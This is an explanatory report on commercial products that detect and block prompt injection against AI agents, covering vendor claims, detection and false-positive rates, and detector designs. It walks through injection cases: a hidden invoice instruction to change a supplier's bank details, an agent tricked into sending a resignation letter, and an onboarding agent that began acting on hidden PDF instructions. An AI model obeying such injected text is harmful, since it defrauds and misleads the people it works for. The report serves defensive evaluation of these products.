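# Commercial Security Products for AI Agents: Threat Intelligence and Runtime Blocking of Prompt Injection

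## What are these products meant to protect against?

Companies that sell security software for AI agents offer to monitor an agent while it works and stop attacks before they take effect. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as email, web browsing, a database or a command line. These companies are most concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. They collect examples of such attacks and say this keeps their blocking up to date.

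### One task, step by step

Suppose a worker in an accounts department asks an agent to summarise the unread email in an inbox and file any invoices. The model at the centre of the agent receives its input as one long text, called its context, which initially holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the worker's request. The model responds with a tool call, a line of structured text that requests the unread messages. Ordinary software runs the call, fetches twelve emails and appends them to the context. Text that a tool returns is called tool output. The model then produces its next step from everything in the context, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

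One of the twelve emails comes from an outsider. It looks like a routine invoice but contains a line telling the assistant to change a supplier's bank details. The outsider needed only the worker's email address for this attack, and never logged in, sent malware or stole a password. Once the software has appended the messages, the outsider's line is in the same context as the worker's request.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, an October 2026 report on research by the email security company Barracuda, describes a real invoice email with hidden text. The text directed the AI summarising the email to add a false urgent action that changed a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the company's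 own browser agent in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, it sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

A security product can intervene in this cycle between the tool and the context, or between the model and the tool it is about to call. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) treats the first arrangement as standard. In that arrangement, a detector (a rule or model that labels text as an attack or as harmless) screens every tool output before the model receives it. If the detector flags an output, the software either drops it or stops the task and asks a human. A false alarm therefore leaves the worker's task unfinished.

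### Instructions and data in one stream

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the flaw behind prompt injection as similar, since in both cases instructions and data share a channel. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be prevented. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can use a parameterised query, which guarantees that the engine never runs a user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that emails, web pages and trusted instructions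 become a single token sequence, which the same layers of the network process.

Developers attach a role label to each stretch of text (developer, user, tool) and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels determine which role the model internally assigns to text. They placed identical passages under different labels and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text that was written like a user's request but carried the tool label, and the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. The models' internal representation of who was speaking depended more on how the text sounded than on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success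 rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still recommends delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good practice, but adds that they "do not create a hard security boundary". In the inbox example, the model will probably ignore the outsider's line most of the time, but nobody can promise that it always will. David C expects that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be, and tells risk owners that no product or appliance will remove the risk entirely. OpenAI, which has commercial reasons to be optimistic, wrote in the same month that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

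### What the agent may do

If the model does follow the outsider's instruction, the damage depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read the inbox can produce a false summary. One that can also send mail can forward confidential messages, and one with write access to the supplier database can redirect payments. David C's general rule is that the worst case is whatever would happen if the attacker were given those tools directly. A browser agent that acts inside a user's logged-in accounts could therefore do much of what the user could, including sending money and deleting files.

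Settings that look minor can therefore matter more than the choice of model. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* explains that Anthropic's assistant asks before sending Gmail messages by default, but can send, answer and forward them without approval if the user permits it. With the default, the outsider's line would have to get past the worker as well as the model. Without it, the assistant's speed helps the attacker, since an assistant with inbox access can act on an email the instant it arrives, as IEEE Spectrum reported.

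David C also relays a stricter principle: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger may not edit the supplier database, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email may not edit it either. The principle is attractive, but in the inbox task, applying it strictly would stop the agent from filing invoices as the worker asked, because a stranger has no right to put files in the company's folders. A workable version has to allow some narrow action, such as saving an attachment to one folder, and refuse the rest.

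Permissions also do little about a false summary, because they limit what the agent does but not what it tells people. In Barracuda's invoice case, the AI did not need access to any payment system, because the employee was supposed to make the payment after reading the summary. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, grades web-based injections by the attacker's aim, from nonsense output at the low end, through biased hiring decisions and unauthorised payments, up to the destruction of data. It grades by aim partly because defenders rarely get to see which attacks worked.

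### Related attacks under the same label

The email in the example is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker places the text in content that the agent reads. NIST distinguishes indirect from direct injection by who mounts the attack. A third party mounts an indirect injection, and the system's main user is often the victim. In a direct injection, the main user is the attacker, as the worker would be if they typed instructions meant to override the developer's.

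NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on what a model will produce, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. The attack targets the developer's policy, and the user may be happy with the result. The industry uses the term more loosely. Unit 42 applies "jailbreak methods" to ways of wording an injection hidden in a web page, which is not a jailbreak under NIST's definition.

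Attackers can also reach an agent through poisoned software packages and tools. A developer, or the agent itself, installs a component containing an attacker's malicious code or connects a tool whose description contains malicious instructions. NIST points out that AI systems inherit these supply-chain risks from ordinary software and add new ones through third-party models and plugins. One incident can involve more than one category of threat, as when indirect injection leads to bad code. Barracuda described web documentation that an attacker had altered so that a coding assistant reading it might insert a line that steals credentials.

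Many of the products cover all of these, which makes sense for customers but makes the sellers' figures hard to interpret. A seller's total of blocked attacks could include an employee coaxing a chatbot to swear, a known malicious package and an invoice containing malicious instructions. These need different defences, and success against one is little evidence of success against another.

### Threat intelligence before and after

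Threat intelligence, which long predates AI agents, is organised information about attacks and attackers that defenders use to prepare. Its simplest item is the file hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Copies of the same malicious file have the same hash, so once one company has identified the file, every other company can easily recognise it. Defenders also collect the network addresses from which attackers send malware or to which stolen data flows. YARA, a tool for writing malware rules, can match variants that no longer share a hash. An analyst lists strings or byte sequences typical of a malware family and sets conditions on how they must combine. Organisations share hashes, addresses and rules through threat feeds, which are regularly updated streams that software can read.

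The method works because attackers reuse code and servers. Changing one byte of a file changes its hash, but rewriting the working parts of a program or moving to new servers takes effort. However, NIST recounts an incident in which someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal threat intelligence service then misclassified that family.

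An instruction in ordinary language gives a defender much less to match against. The outsider's line about bank details could be reworded in thousands of ways, in any language, without changing its meaning, and each version would have a different hash. Older email filters, which look for malware or malformed links, find nothing wrong with such text, according to IEEE Spectrum. Sender addresses are also less useful than one would hope. One message that Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get through filters that rely on the sender's reputation. Hostile websites are easier to list, and Unit 42 publishes their addresses as indicators of compromise, the traditional term for traces that reveal an attack.

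The best measurement of the difficulty comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026), which searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injections. It used 3,963 distinct patterns, made by taking known phrases and swapping in alternative verbs and objects. These produced 31,206 matches, and a partly manual review confirmed 15,387 of them (49%) as real injections. The rest were texts such as tutorials, documentation and news articles that mentioned the same phrases. A company whose staff read about security would get the same kind of false matches in its own email.

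More encouragingly, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed cases in the same study. Attackers and website owners copy one another, so patterns learned from one site do catch text on others. But the search could only find injections that contained one of the listed phrases, so the 95% describes common injections and excludes any that avoided them. David C is wary of blocklists because injections can be reworded endlessly.

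### Four rates

Claims about these products rely on four quantities, one of which is the detection rate, the share of real attacks that a detector flags. Liu ran detectors on 432 tool outputs that contained injections. One detector flagged 312 of them, a detection rate of 72.2%.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Another of Liu's detectors flagged 100 of 339 harmless tool outputs (29.5%), including a plain confirmation that a password had changed. An agent reads several outputs per task, and a single alarm is enough to stop it, so that detector would have halted 58 of the 97 tasks.

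The base rate is the share of all screened items that are attacks: one hostile email in every thousand makes 0.1%. It decides how much an alarm is worth. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) calculates how the share of real alarms falls as attacks become rarer, using a detector that scored very well on ordinary test data. When one item in ten was an attack, 89.3% of the detector's alarms were real. When one item in a thousand was an attack, a mix Shire and Kim consider realistic, 7.0% of its alarms were real. In both cases the detector was about 75 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless item, but with 999 harmless items for every attack, it still raised about 13 false alarms for each real one.

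Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which models summarised web pages containing injections. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and its success as "distinct events". If a detector flags an email containing an injection that the model would have ignored, its detection rate rises but it prevents no harm. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if it gets past the detector, even if the model doesn't act on it. Other authors would call this a missed detection. With a detector that misses 28% of attacks and a model that obeys 8% of them, about 2% would succeed if the two failures were independent. But NIST warns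 that detection systems may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor, so buyers can't simply multiply the two rates, and the true figure could be as high as 8%.

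## What do the vendors claim?

Vendors publish some of these rates, but much of their advertising uses other numbers, such as how many types of attack a product covers or how many attack prompts the vendor has collected. Some claims include no numbers.

### Who sells these products

Counts of the vendors vary widely. Agent Security Index, a website that catalogues tools for protecting agents, listed 102 on 20 November 2026. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists 457 vendors, partly because it includes related fields such as securing AI-generated code. The count is not neutral, because Prompt Security sells agent security itself and belongs to SentinelOne, which makes endpoint software (security software that runs on laptops and servers). The map places 233 vendors under runtime protection and guardrails, the part of the market closest to prompt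 injection. More than half of the vendors on the map started between 2023 and 2025, so few have much of a record to examine.

The research firm Gartner expects the market for securing AI to reach nearly $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% from 2026, according to The Paypers' *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A*.

Established security firms have often bought AI specialists instead of building their own products. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, a 2025 analyst's note, counts eight such purchases in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion together. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy two more start-ups (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). A month later, F5 agreed to buy Zenity in the largest deal of the group (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). The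 prices below come from Forrester for deals up to 2025, from Otto for Zenity, and from The Wall Street Journal, via Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M*, for CrowdStrike's two latest.

| Buyer | AI specialist | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million (estimate) |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million |
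| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI (agreed November 2026) | about $400 million |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode (agreed November 2026) | $95 million |
| F5 | Zenity (agreed December 2026) | about $700 million |

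Forrester thinks the acquiring companies wanted staff and speed and, above all, wanted to avoid being the only large vendor with nothing to say about AI security. The acquisitions also changed product names. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, and CalypsoAI's product is now F5 AI Guardrails. A performance figure published under an old name may describe a product that has since changed.

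The large cloud providers sell detectors alongside the models they host. Microsoft has Azure AI Content Safety Prompt Shields, Amazon has Bedrock Guardrails and Google has Model Armor. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, sells a similar filter as an add-on for enterprise customers. A customer who already rents models from one of these providers can switch on its detector with little work, but the coverage of agents may be incomplete. In the inbox example, the invoice email would arrive as a tool response. According to Agent Security Index, Prompt Shields can scan tool responses only for certain supported tools, and that feature is still a preview.

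Other AI specialists remain independent. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). On the same day, a younger company, AIR Security, launched publicly with $50 million (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Model developers are also entering this market. OpenAI announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, which tests agents for weaknesses (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

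Some of the products are free. *The agent itself has become its own entity to secure* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a free Mac program, released by Bitdefender in October, that blocks malicious actions by agents. Agent Security Index lists 102 tools, 42 of them open source, including Meta's LlamaFirewall. Some of the free tools are no longer updated. The maintainers of LLM Guard archived it in July 2026, and Vigil last received new code in January 2024. Any detector that depends on knowing recent attacks will get worse if nobody updates it.

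### Types of product

Agent Security Index sorts the tools it lists into six categories. Seventeen of the tools are prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails, which inspect the text going into or coming out of a model. This category includes the Check Point, F5 and Prompt Security products and the cloud providers' services.

Another seventeen deal with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP gateway controls which tools an agent can reach, and an MCP scanner checks the tools for hidden instructions and other flaws. AIR Security's firewall, for example, checks the plugins and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) that a company's agents use for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. Fortinet's FortiAIGate is a gateway that also screens text, and the index lists it under firewalls, so the categories are approximate.

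The largest category, with 23 tools, covers platforms that find the agents in a company, monitor them and enforce policy. Zenity and HiddenLayer sell this sort of product, as does CrowdStrike, whose main business is endpoint software. In September, CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian, which runs on the same machine as the agent (CrowdStrike, 2026). It can therefore see the files the agent opens and the programs it starts, unlike a service that only receives text. Arcjet also entered this part of the market in September, with a product to track and control agents in production (Riley, 2026).

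The remaining 45 tools mostly operate before or after an attack. Sixteen, including Promptfoo and Dreadnode, test agents by attacking them. Another sixteen manage agents' credentials and permissions, and thirteen record what agents did. So at most 57 of the 102 tools are designed to stop an attack while an agent is working.

The index's descriptions are checked against vendors' websites. The index also has a place for laboratory results, but its entries for the guardrail products named here are all labeled "Lab: pending".

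### Attack types covered

Some vendors advertise the number of attack types that a product handles. On its product page for *AI Runtime Security*, Palo Alto Networks offers to block more than 30 types of prompt injection and jailbreak. The page is undated and does not name the types or give a test set, detection rate or false-positive rate for them. Its one precise figure, 99.58%, is the product's accuracy at detecting malware, though a hurried reader could mistake it for a result on prompt injection.

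Even with a full list, the number of types covered would be a poor measure of protection, because a vendor can fairly claim to cover a type after catching a single example of it. A product that catches one attack in ten across 30 types covers more types than one that catches nine in ten across five, but the narrower product could easily be the better buy. A few templates make up most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, so a buyer would want to know which types are common and how often the product catches each one.

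The total also depends on how finely a vendor divides attacks into types, because there is no agreed list. CrowdStrike counts more than 200 techniques and Palo Alto Networks counts 30 types, but this does not show that CrowdStrike's product stops more attacks. Palo Alto Networks also counts jailbreaks and prompt injections together, so some of its 30 types may have little relevance to an agent that reads a hostile email.

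### The size of the collection

Other vendors advertise what they know about attacks. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a collection of over 300,000 adversarial prompts, acquired with Pangea, and a list of over 150 techniques. Seven months later, CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 more techniques, bringing the list to more than 200, and called the list the industry's largest. When it announced that it was buying Lakera, Check Point (2025) advertised more than 80 million "adversarial patterns" from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a language model.

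CrowdStrike supports its claim better than most. It publishes the taxonomy, and its July announcement lists five of the new techniques with a code and description for each, so outsiders can see what it counts as a technique. Some entries describe how an attack is worded, and others describe how it reaches the model, for instance through a user who unknowingly pastes it into a document. CrowdStrike also warns that one incident may combine several techniques. Two hundred techniques can form 19,900 pairs, so a detector that recognises each technique alone has been exposed to only a small part of what an attacker could try.

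Neither company explains how it counts its prompts. Check Point does not define a pattern, so its count of 80 million does not show that it has 250 times more knowledge than CrowdStrike, which counts 300,000. Players of a game often try small variations on the same idea, and each attempt could count separately. Neither vendor reports how many distinct attacks remain after removing near-copies, or how many came from criminals rather than players or the vendor's own researchers. The source matters because a prompt written to beat a game may not much resemble a real attack, such as a false instruction in an invoice.

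A large collection of attacks is still useful, since a vendor can train and test detectors on it. But the advertising is imprecise about the difference between collecting attacks and stopping them. In July the 200 techniques were entries in a research catalogue. By the autumn, CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian* presented the same number as a product feature, the ability to detect injections "spanning 200+ techniques". That may well be true, but CrowdStrike gives no per-technique results that would let a buyer check.

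### Accuracy and speed

Of the vendors' claims, those about accuracy come closest to the rates a buyer needs. In the table, "none" means the vendor gives no figure or no basis with the claim.

| Vendor and date | Detection | False positives | Time per check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point, September 2025 | above 98% | below 0.5% | under 50 ms | none |
| CrowdStrike, December 2025 | "up to 99% efficacy" | none | under 30 ms | internal benchmark |
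| CrowdStrike, autumn 2026 | 99% | none | 100 ms or less | internal benchmark |
| Lakera's evaluation guide, undated | none | about 0.1% | under 150 ms | buyer's own data |
| Straiker, undated | 98.1% "detection accuracy" | 6 to 21 times lower than "frontier model judges" | under 300 ms | none |

CrowdStrike uses the same footnote both times to attribute its figures to internal benchmark testing, but does not describe the benchmark. The detection figure hardly changed between the two dates, while the time allowed for each check more than tripled. CrowdStrike does not explain the change, and the figures from the two dates may describe different software, since Falcon Guardian launched in between. A later Falcon Guardian page, which advertises features that CrowdStrike announced in November, gives no performance figures.

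A detection rate is nearly useless without a false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything detects every attack. Check Point, to its credit, gives both. If one item in a thousand is an attack, its figures imply that about one alarm in six is real. For an agent that reads 20 tool outputs per task, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would cause at least one false alarm in about 10% of harmless tasks, if the errors were independent. Many companies would find that hard to accept, even though Check Point's figure is good by the standards of this market.

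Check Point does not describe the attacks or the harmless text behind these numbers, or give the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so the two rates should be read together only if they were measured at the same threshold. Check Point does not say that they were.

*Defend AI Runtime Security & Guardrails*, from the start-up Straiker, is even harder to interpret. It claims 98.1% accuracy but doesn't define the term. Accuracy usually means the share of all items, hostile and harmless, that a detector labels correctly. If only 2% of the items in a test are attacks, a detector that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate. Straiker may mean the detection rate instead. It gives false positives only in comparison with judges, which are unnamed general-purpose models asked to decide whether something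 is an attack. If the judges wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items, Straiker's rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. If they flagged 1%, it would be a tenth of that. The same page links to Straiker's own article arguing that input filtering fails against indirect injection. This doesn't contradict the product, which also inspects tool calls.

The most useful claim in the table comes from Lakera's guide for customers evaluating its detector. The guide describes a four-phase trial in which the customer tests the detector on attacks, then on harmless data from the customer's own application, then measures both error rates with a chosen policy, and finally connects the detector to the real system. Lakera warns that public test sets can contain wrong labels, and says a common cause of false alarms is sending the developer's instructions to the detector as if a user had written them. It describes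 four sensitivity levels and recommends starting with a lenient one. Lakera says a successful evaluation typically achieves a false-positive rate of about 0.1% on the customer's own data.

Customers can check that figure, unlike the others. But during the trial the customer and Lakera adjust the policy to reduce false alarms, so a low rate at the end is partly the result of the adjustment. The guide does not give the detection rate that typically remains afterwards. A customer who tunes the policy on one set of harmless data and reports the result on the same set will also understate the false alarm rate.

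Speed is easier to verify, since anyone with access to the service can time it. According to Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, response time depends on the length of the text and on which detectors the customer has turned on. This may be why Check Point advertised 50 milliseconds for the Lakera platform while Lakera's own guide allows 150. Lasso Security claims under five milliseconds on ordinary processors, which Agent Security Index reports as the vendor's own benchmark, but this figure can't be compared with the others without the text length.

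A common test would settle some of this. *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), from AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards for testing security software, was still a proposed draft in June 2026.

### What a product would have stopped

After a well-known attack, vendors often announce that their product would have prevented it. Operant AI (2026) made this claim in April about an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that routes requests between language models. According to Operant, someone uploaded a poisoned version to PyPI, the public store of Python packages, in March. Six minutes later, an AI-powered code editor automatically downloaded it to a developer's machine without the developer's knowledge, because other software depended on it. The package collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, tried to spread to other systems and installed itself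 so that it would survive a restart.

Operant was launching CodeInjectionGuard, which inspects packages as an agent downloads them, checks the commands the agent runs and restricts which files it can read. The company says the product "would have stopped" the LiteLLM attack by scanning the package before the malicious part could run.

This claim is about malicious code, not prompt injection, since nobody needed to mislead a model with words. Operant describes the incident and the product's functions in more detail than many such claims include, but it does not report testing the product on the poisoned package or give a false-positive rate. That rate matters because the product looks for signs such as obfuscated code and encoded text, which some harmless packages also contain.

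The harder problem is that the LiteLLM package was a known attack by April, so any vendor could have added a rule for it. A fair test would use the product as it stood before the attack and count how many harmless packages it stopped with the same settings. Part of Operant's claim is plausible even without such a test. A rule that keeps agents from reading access keys would protect the keys from a package not yet recognised as malicious, provided the rule applied to the package's own attempt to read them.

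Rein Security, a start-up founded in 2024, makes the stronger claim that its product stopped a real attack. According to The Paypers, a large company's onboarding agent opened a PDF with hidden instructions to act outside its role, and Rein detected and blocked the action. This is better evidence than a hypothetical attack, and the blocked action suggests that the agent had already started to obey the instructions. But Rein does not name the customer, and one success does not show how many similar attacks got through.

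### What investigators can see

The last group of claims is about investigation. HiddenLayer (2026) says its agent product, announced in March, lets a security team reconstruct every session to see how an agent used data and tools, search across sessions for odd behaviour, and turn its findings into blocking rules. In the inbox example, an investigator could trace a changed bank account back to the email the agent had read just before.

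HiddenLayer's announcement contains customer quotations but no measurements, and the quotations are weaker evidence than they appear. An AI security leader at AstraZeneca describes the company's goal of monitoring its agents and the capabilities it is putting in place, but reports no results from using the product. A buyer would want to know which agents the product can monitor, whether its record includes the full text of each tool output, and how long it keeps the record.

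TrojAI announced a similar feature in the same month. According to Help Net Security's *TrojAI unveils new capabilities to secure agentic AI beyond the prompt layer*, it captures an agent's full execution trace, including the tools it used, its memory and the data it retrieved. The feature was in private preview when it was announced, so most customers could not yet use it. CrowdStrike marks several parts of Falcon Guardian as coming soon, including discovery of agents on cloud systems.

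Claims of this sort are easier to check than claims about detection, because a customer can have an agent carry out a known task and compare the product's record with what the agent did. They are also more modest. A complete record helps a team understand an attack and repair the damage, but by itself it would not have kept the supplier's payment from going to the wrong account.

Akamai, which sells web security and content delivery, makes unusually modest claims about blocking. Its new product, described in Akamai's *Agent Security*, starts in a read-only mode that cannot interrupt an agent, and customers turn on blocking only for the agents they choose. This keeps false alarms from disrupting work at first, but it also leaves attacks unblocked until the customer turns blocking on. According to Sundaram's *Our Vision for Securing the AI Agents Your Business Builds*, the product will go on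 sale in the first quarter of 2027, so customers have no experience with it yet.

Akamai also promises to show whether each attack succeeded, which a count of detections cannot do, but it does not explain how the product determines this. A log of tool calls would clearly show an email forwarded to a stranger, but it would not reveal a false summary, because the agent's actions look the same whether or not the summary is true. The employee who reads the summary may be the only person able to notice the error.

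## How does a product decide to block something?

A security product can act only on what passes through the point where the customer installs it, so its position limits which detection methods are useful. For example, a filter on incoming email cannot stop a payment that the model has already requested, and a check on payments may never receive the email that prompted the request.

### Where a product can sit

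The earliest point at which a product can block an attack is before the model, when it receives the user's request and can refuse it. In Arcjet's *Claude Agent SDK agent guard*, a refusal erases the prompt before the model receives it. This helps when the user is the attacker, but not in the inbox example, where the worker's request is harmless and the attack arrives later in an email.

A gateway also sits in front of the model, but it relays every call between the application and the model's provider. Applications generally resend the accumulated context at each step, so the gateway also receives the emails once the agent has fetched them. CrowdStrike's *Collectors Overview* lists tool definitions and tool results among the contents of these calls, and the company's gateway integrations can block or redact both the calls and the model's responses. (The documentation calls the product AIDR,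 which CrowdStrike has since developed into Falcon Guardian.) CrowdStrike's browser extensions can block what an employee types into a chatbot, but they only report problems in the reply.

A product between the tool and the model receives tool output directly. CrowdStrike's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) collector* describes a proxy that relays traffic between an agent and its MCP servers. The proxy checks tool descriptions, the arguments the agent sends and the results, so it would receive the twelve emails as the mail server returned them. It would not receive the worker's request or the model's replies, and it would miss any mail the agent fetched without MCP.

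A product placed between the model and the tool receives each action that the model proposes. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, pauses before each tool call and asks a security product for a decision. That product can be another company's or Microsoft's own Defender, which allows or blocks each action before it runs, according to Microsoft (2026). Copilot Studio sends the checker context including the user's message, recent conversation and earlier tool outputs. But CrowdStrike's checker analyses only the tool's name and the parameters of the call, according to the company's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*. If a stranger got the agent to write a new account number into a supplier's record, the parameters would look like those of any other update, because they don't show who asked for it.

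On the user's computer, a product can cover several of these points by using hooks, which are moments when an agent pauses so that other software can inspect what it is doing. A preview of Microsoft Defender checks the user's prompt, the planned tool call and the tool's response. It works only with agents that provide hooks, and so far supports only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector* uses the same three hooks and lists what they leave out: the model's responses, the developer's standing instructions and the context of subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts.

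Vendors differ on how much they can do at the third hook, after a tool has run. CrowdStrike says its collector can block or alter the tool's response. Arcjet, which also supports Claude Code, says its hooks do not withhold the result from the model at that point, so the outsider's email would reach the model and protection would depend on stopping whatever the agent tried to do next.

### Signatures

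The simplest way to decide is with a signature, a written pattern that matches a known attack. The input is the text alone. For the outsider's line, a signature might be this regular expression:

`(change|update)(\W+\w+){0,5}\W+bank details`

One pattern might match "change" or "update", then up to five other words, then "bank details". The software checks each text against its whole list of patterns. In the strictest setup, a single match is enough to block. Some tools give each pattern a severity and combine the severities of all the matches before deciding.

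This method needs no model and takes very little time. Arcjet reports that its web bot detector, which similarly matches against a long list of patterns, takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

The pattern above would match an honest supplier's note asking the company to update its bank details, and it would miss the outsider's request if it were reworded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured such misses by running the patterns in prompt-shield, Munirathinam's own open-source tool, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly tell a model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections without such keywords. The outsider's line is one of the subtler ones, since a request to change bank details does not need to mention the model's instructions.

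### Small classifiers

A classifier replaces the list of patterns with a neural network that developers train on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The detectors Liu tested have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and are much smaller than the models that run agents.

The software first divides the text into tokens. The network can take only a limited number at a time, from 512 to 2,048 in Liu's set, and twelve emails can easily run past that. Some detectors therefore cut the text into segments, give each a score between 0 and 1, and keep the highest:

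score(text) = max(score(segment 1), …, score(segment *n*))

block if score(text) ≥ threshold

The maximum segment score works better than the average because the attack may occupy only one line of a long text. If eleven segments score 0.02 and the one containing the injected line scores 0.97, the average is only 0.10. But each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm, as does each extra tool output.

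A cut can also fall in the middle of an attack. One detector, Sheltron, splits text into 1,024-token segments that overlap by 256 tokens, so a short sentence at a boundary still appears whole in one of them. Most of the other detectors in Liu's study, when run as their developers document, discard any text over the limit. An email at the end of an overlong batch would then go unchecked, so a buyer should ask a vendor whether its product splits long text or discards the excess.

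Liu ran each detector at its default threshold of 0.5, then again at the threshold where it flagged 1% of harmless tool outputs. At the default, PIGuard flagged 73.1% of the outputs containing injections and 20.0% of the harmless ones. At the stricter threshold, it flagged only 2.1% of the injections, because it had given some harmless outputs scores as high as those it gave the attacks. The password confirmation that it wrongly flagged scored 1.00, the maximum, so no threshold can let that message through and still block anything. Sensitivity settings, like the four levels Lakera offers, help only if the detector usually scores attacks above harmless text.

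The delay depends on the model's size and where it runs. Arcjet checks text for injection on its own servers and says this adds about 100 milliseconds, so an agent that reads 20 tool outputs would take two extra seconds per task if the checks ran one after another. A much smaller Arcjet model, with 18.5 million parameters, looks for personal data inside the customer's own software and takes a median of 6.6 milliseconds.

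A classifier typically fails on text whose form differs from its training examples, even when the words are harmless. Sheltron accepts a marker for the source of the text. When Liu labelled harmless tool outputs as tool results instead of "other", without changing the text, Sheltron's false-positive rate dropped from 28.6% to 10.6%.

Most classifiers also don't receive the user's request, so they can't check whether an instruction in an email relates to the task. Liu added the request to Sheltron's input, a use its developers do not document, and the false-positive rate on the same outputs rose from 10.6% to 26.0%.

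### Language-model judges

General-purpose language models handle that extra information better. As judges, they receive the user's request with the tool output and decide whether the output fits the request. Liu built two judges from open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt contained the request, the tool's name and up to 6,000 characters of its output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The judge was to answer no if the output contained only ordinary requests between people.

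Liu's software did not wait for a written explanation. It took the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer and computed

score = *P*(Yes) / (*P*(Yes) + *P*(No))

If the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.10, the score would be 0.75. The software then compares the score with a threshold, as it would for a classifier. The limit of 6,000 characters is about a thousand words of English, so this judge would also miss the later emails in a full inbox unless the software sent them one at a time.

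Stopping after one word reduces computation, but the whole model still has to process every tool output. The smaller judge has about 38 times as many parameters as the most common size of classifier in the study. Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk, recommends a total delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds for such checks and running the fastest ones first. A vendor could stay within that limit by using a judge only for texts on which faster checks give no clear answer.

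A judge typically fails because of how its question is worded. On one benchmark, with the threshold set for 1% false positives, Liu's smaller judge caught 69% and 61% of two groups of attacks involving code, but only 1% of attacks that changed how the model answered the user's own request. This may be because Liu's question was mainly about unrequested actions, but Liu did not try other wordings. A judge is also a language model with the attacker's text in its context, so it can be manipulated in the same way as the agent it protects.

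### Action policies

An action policy applies fixed rules to the tool call that the model proposes, without examining the emails. Arcjet's documentation explains the design of one such product in detail. Security teams write the product's policies in Rego, the language of the open-source rule evaluator Open Policy Agent. Open Policy Agent describes Rego as declarative, meaning that the author states what result a rule should return and the program works out how to compute it. Rego works on structured data, so it suits tool calls, which consist of named values.

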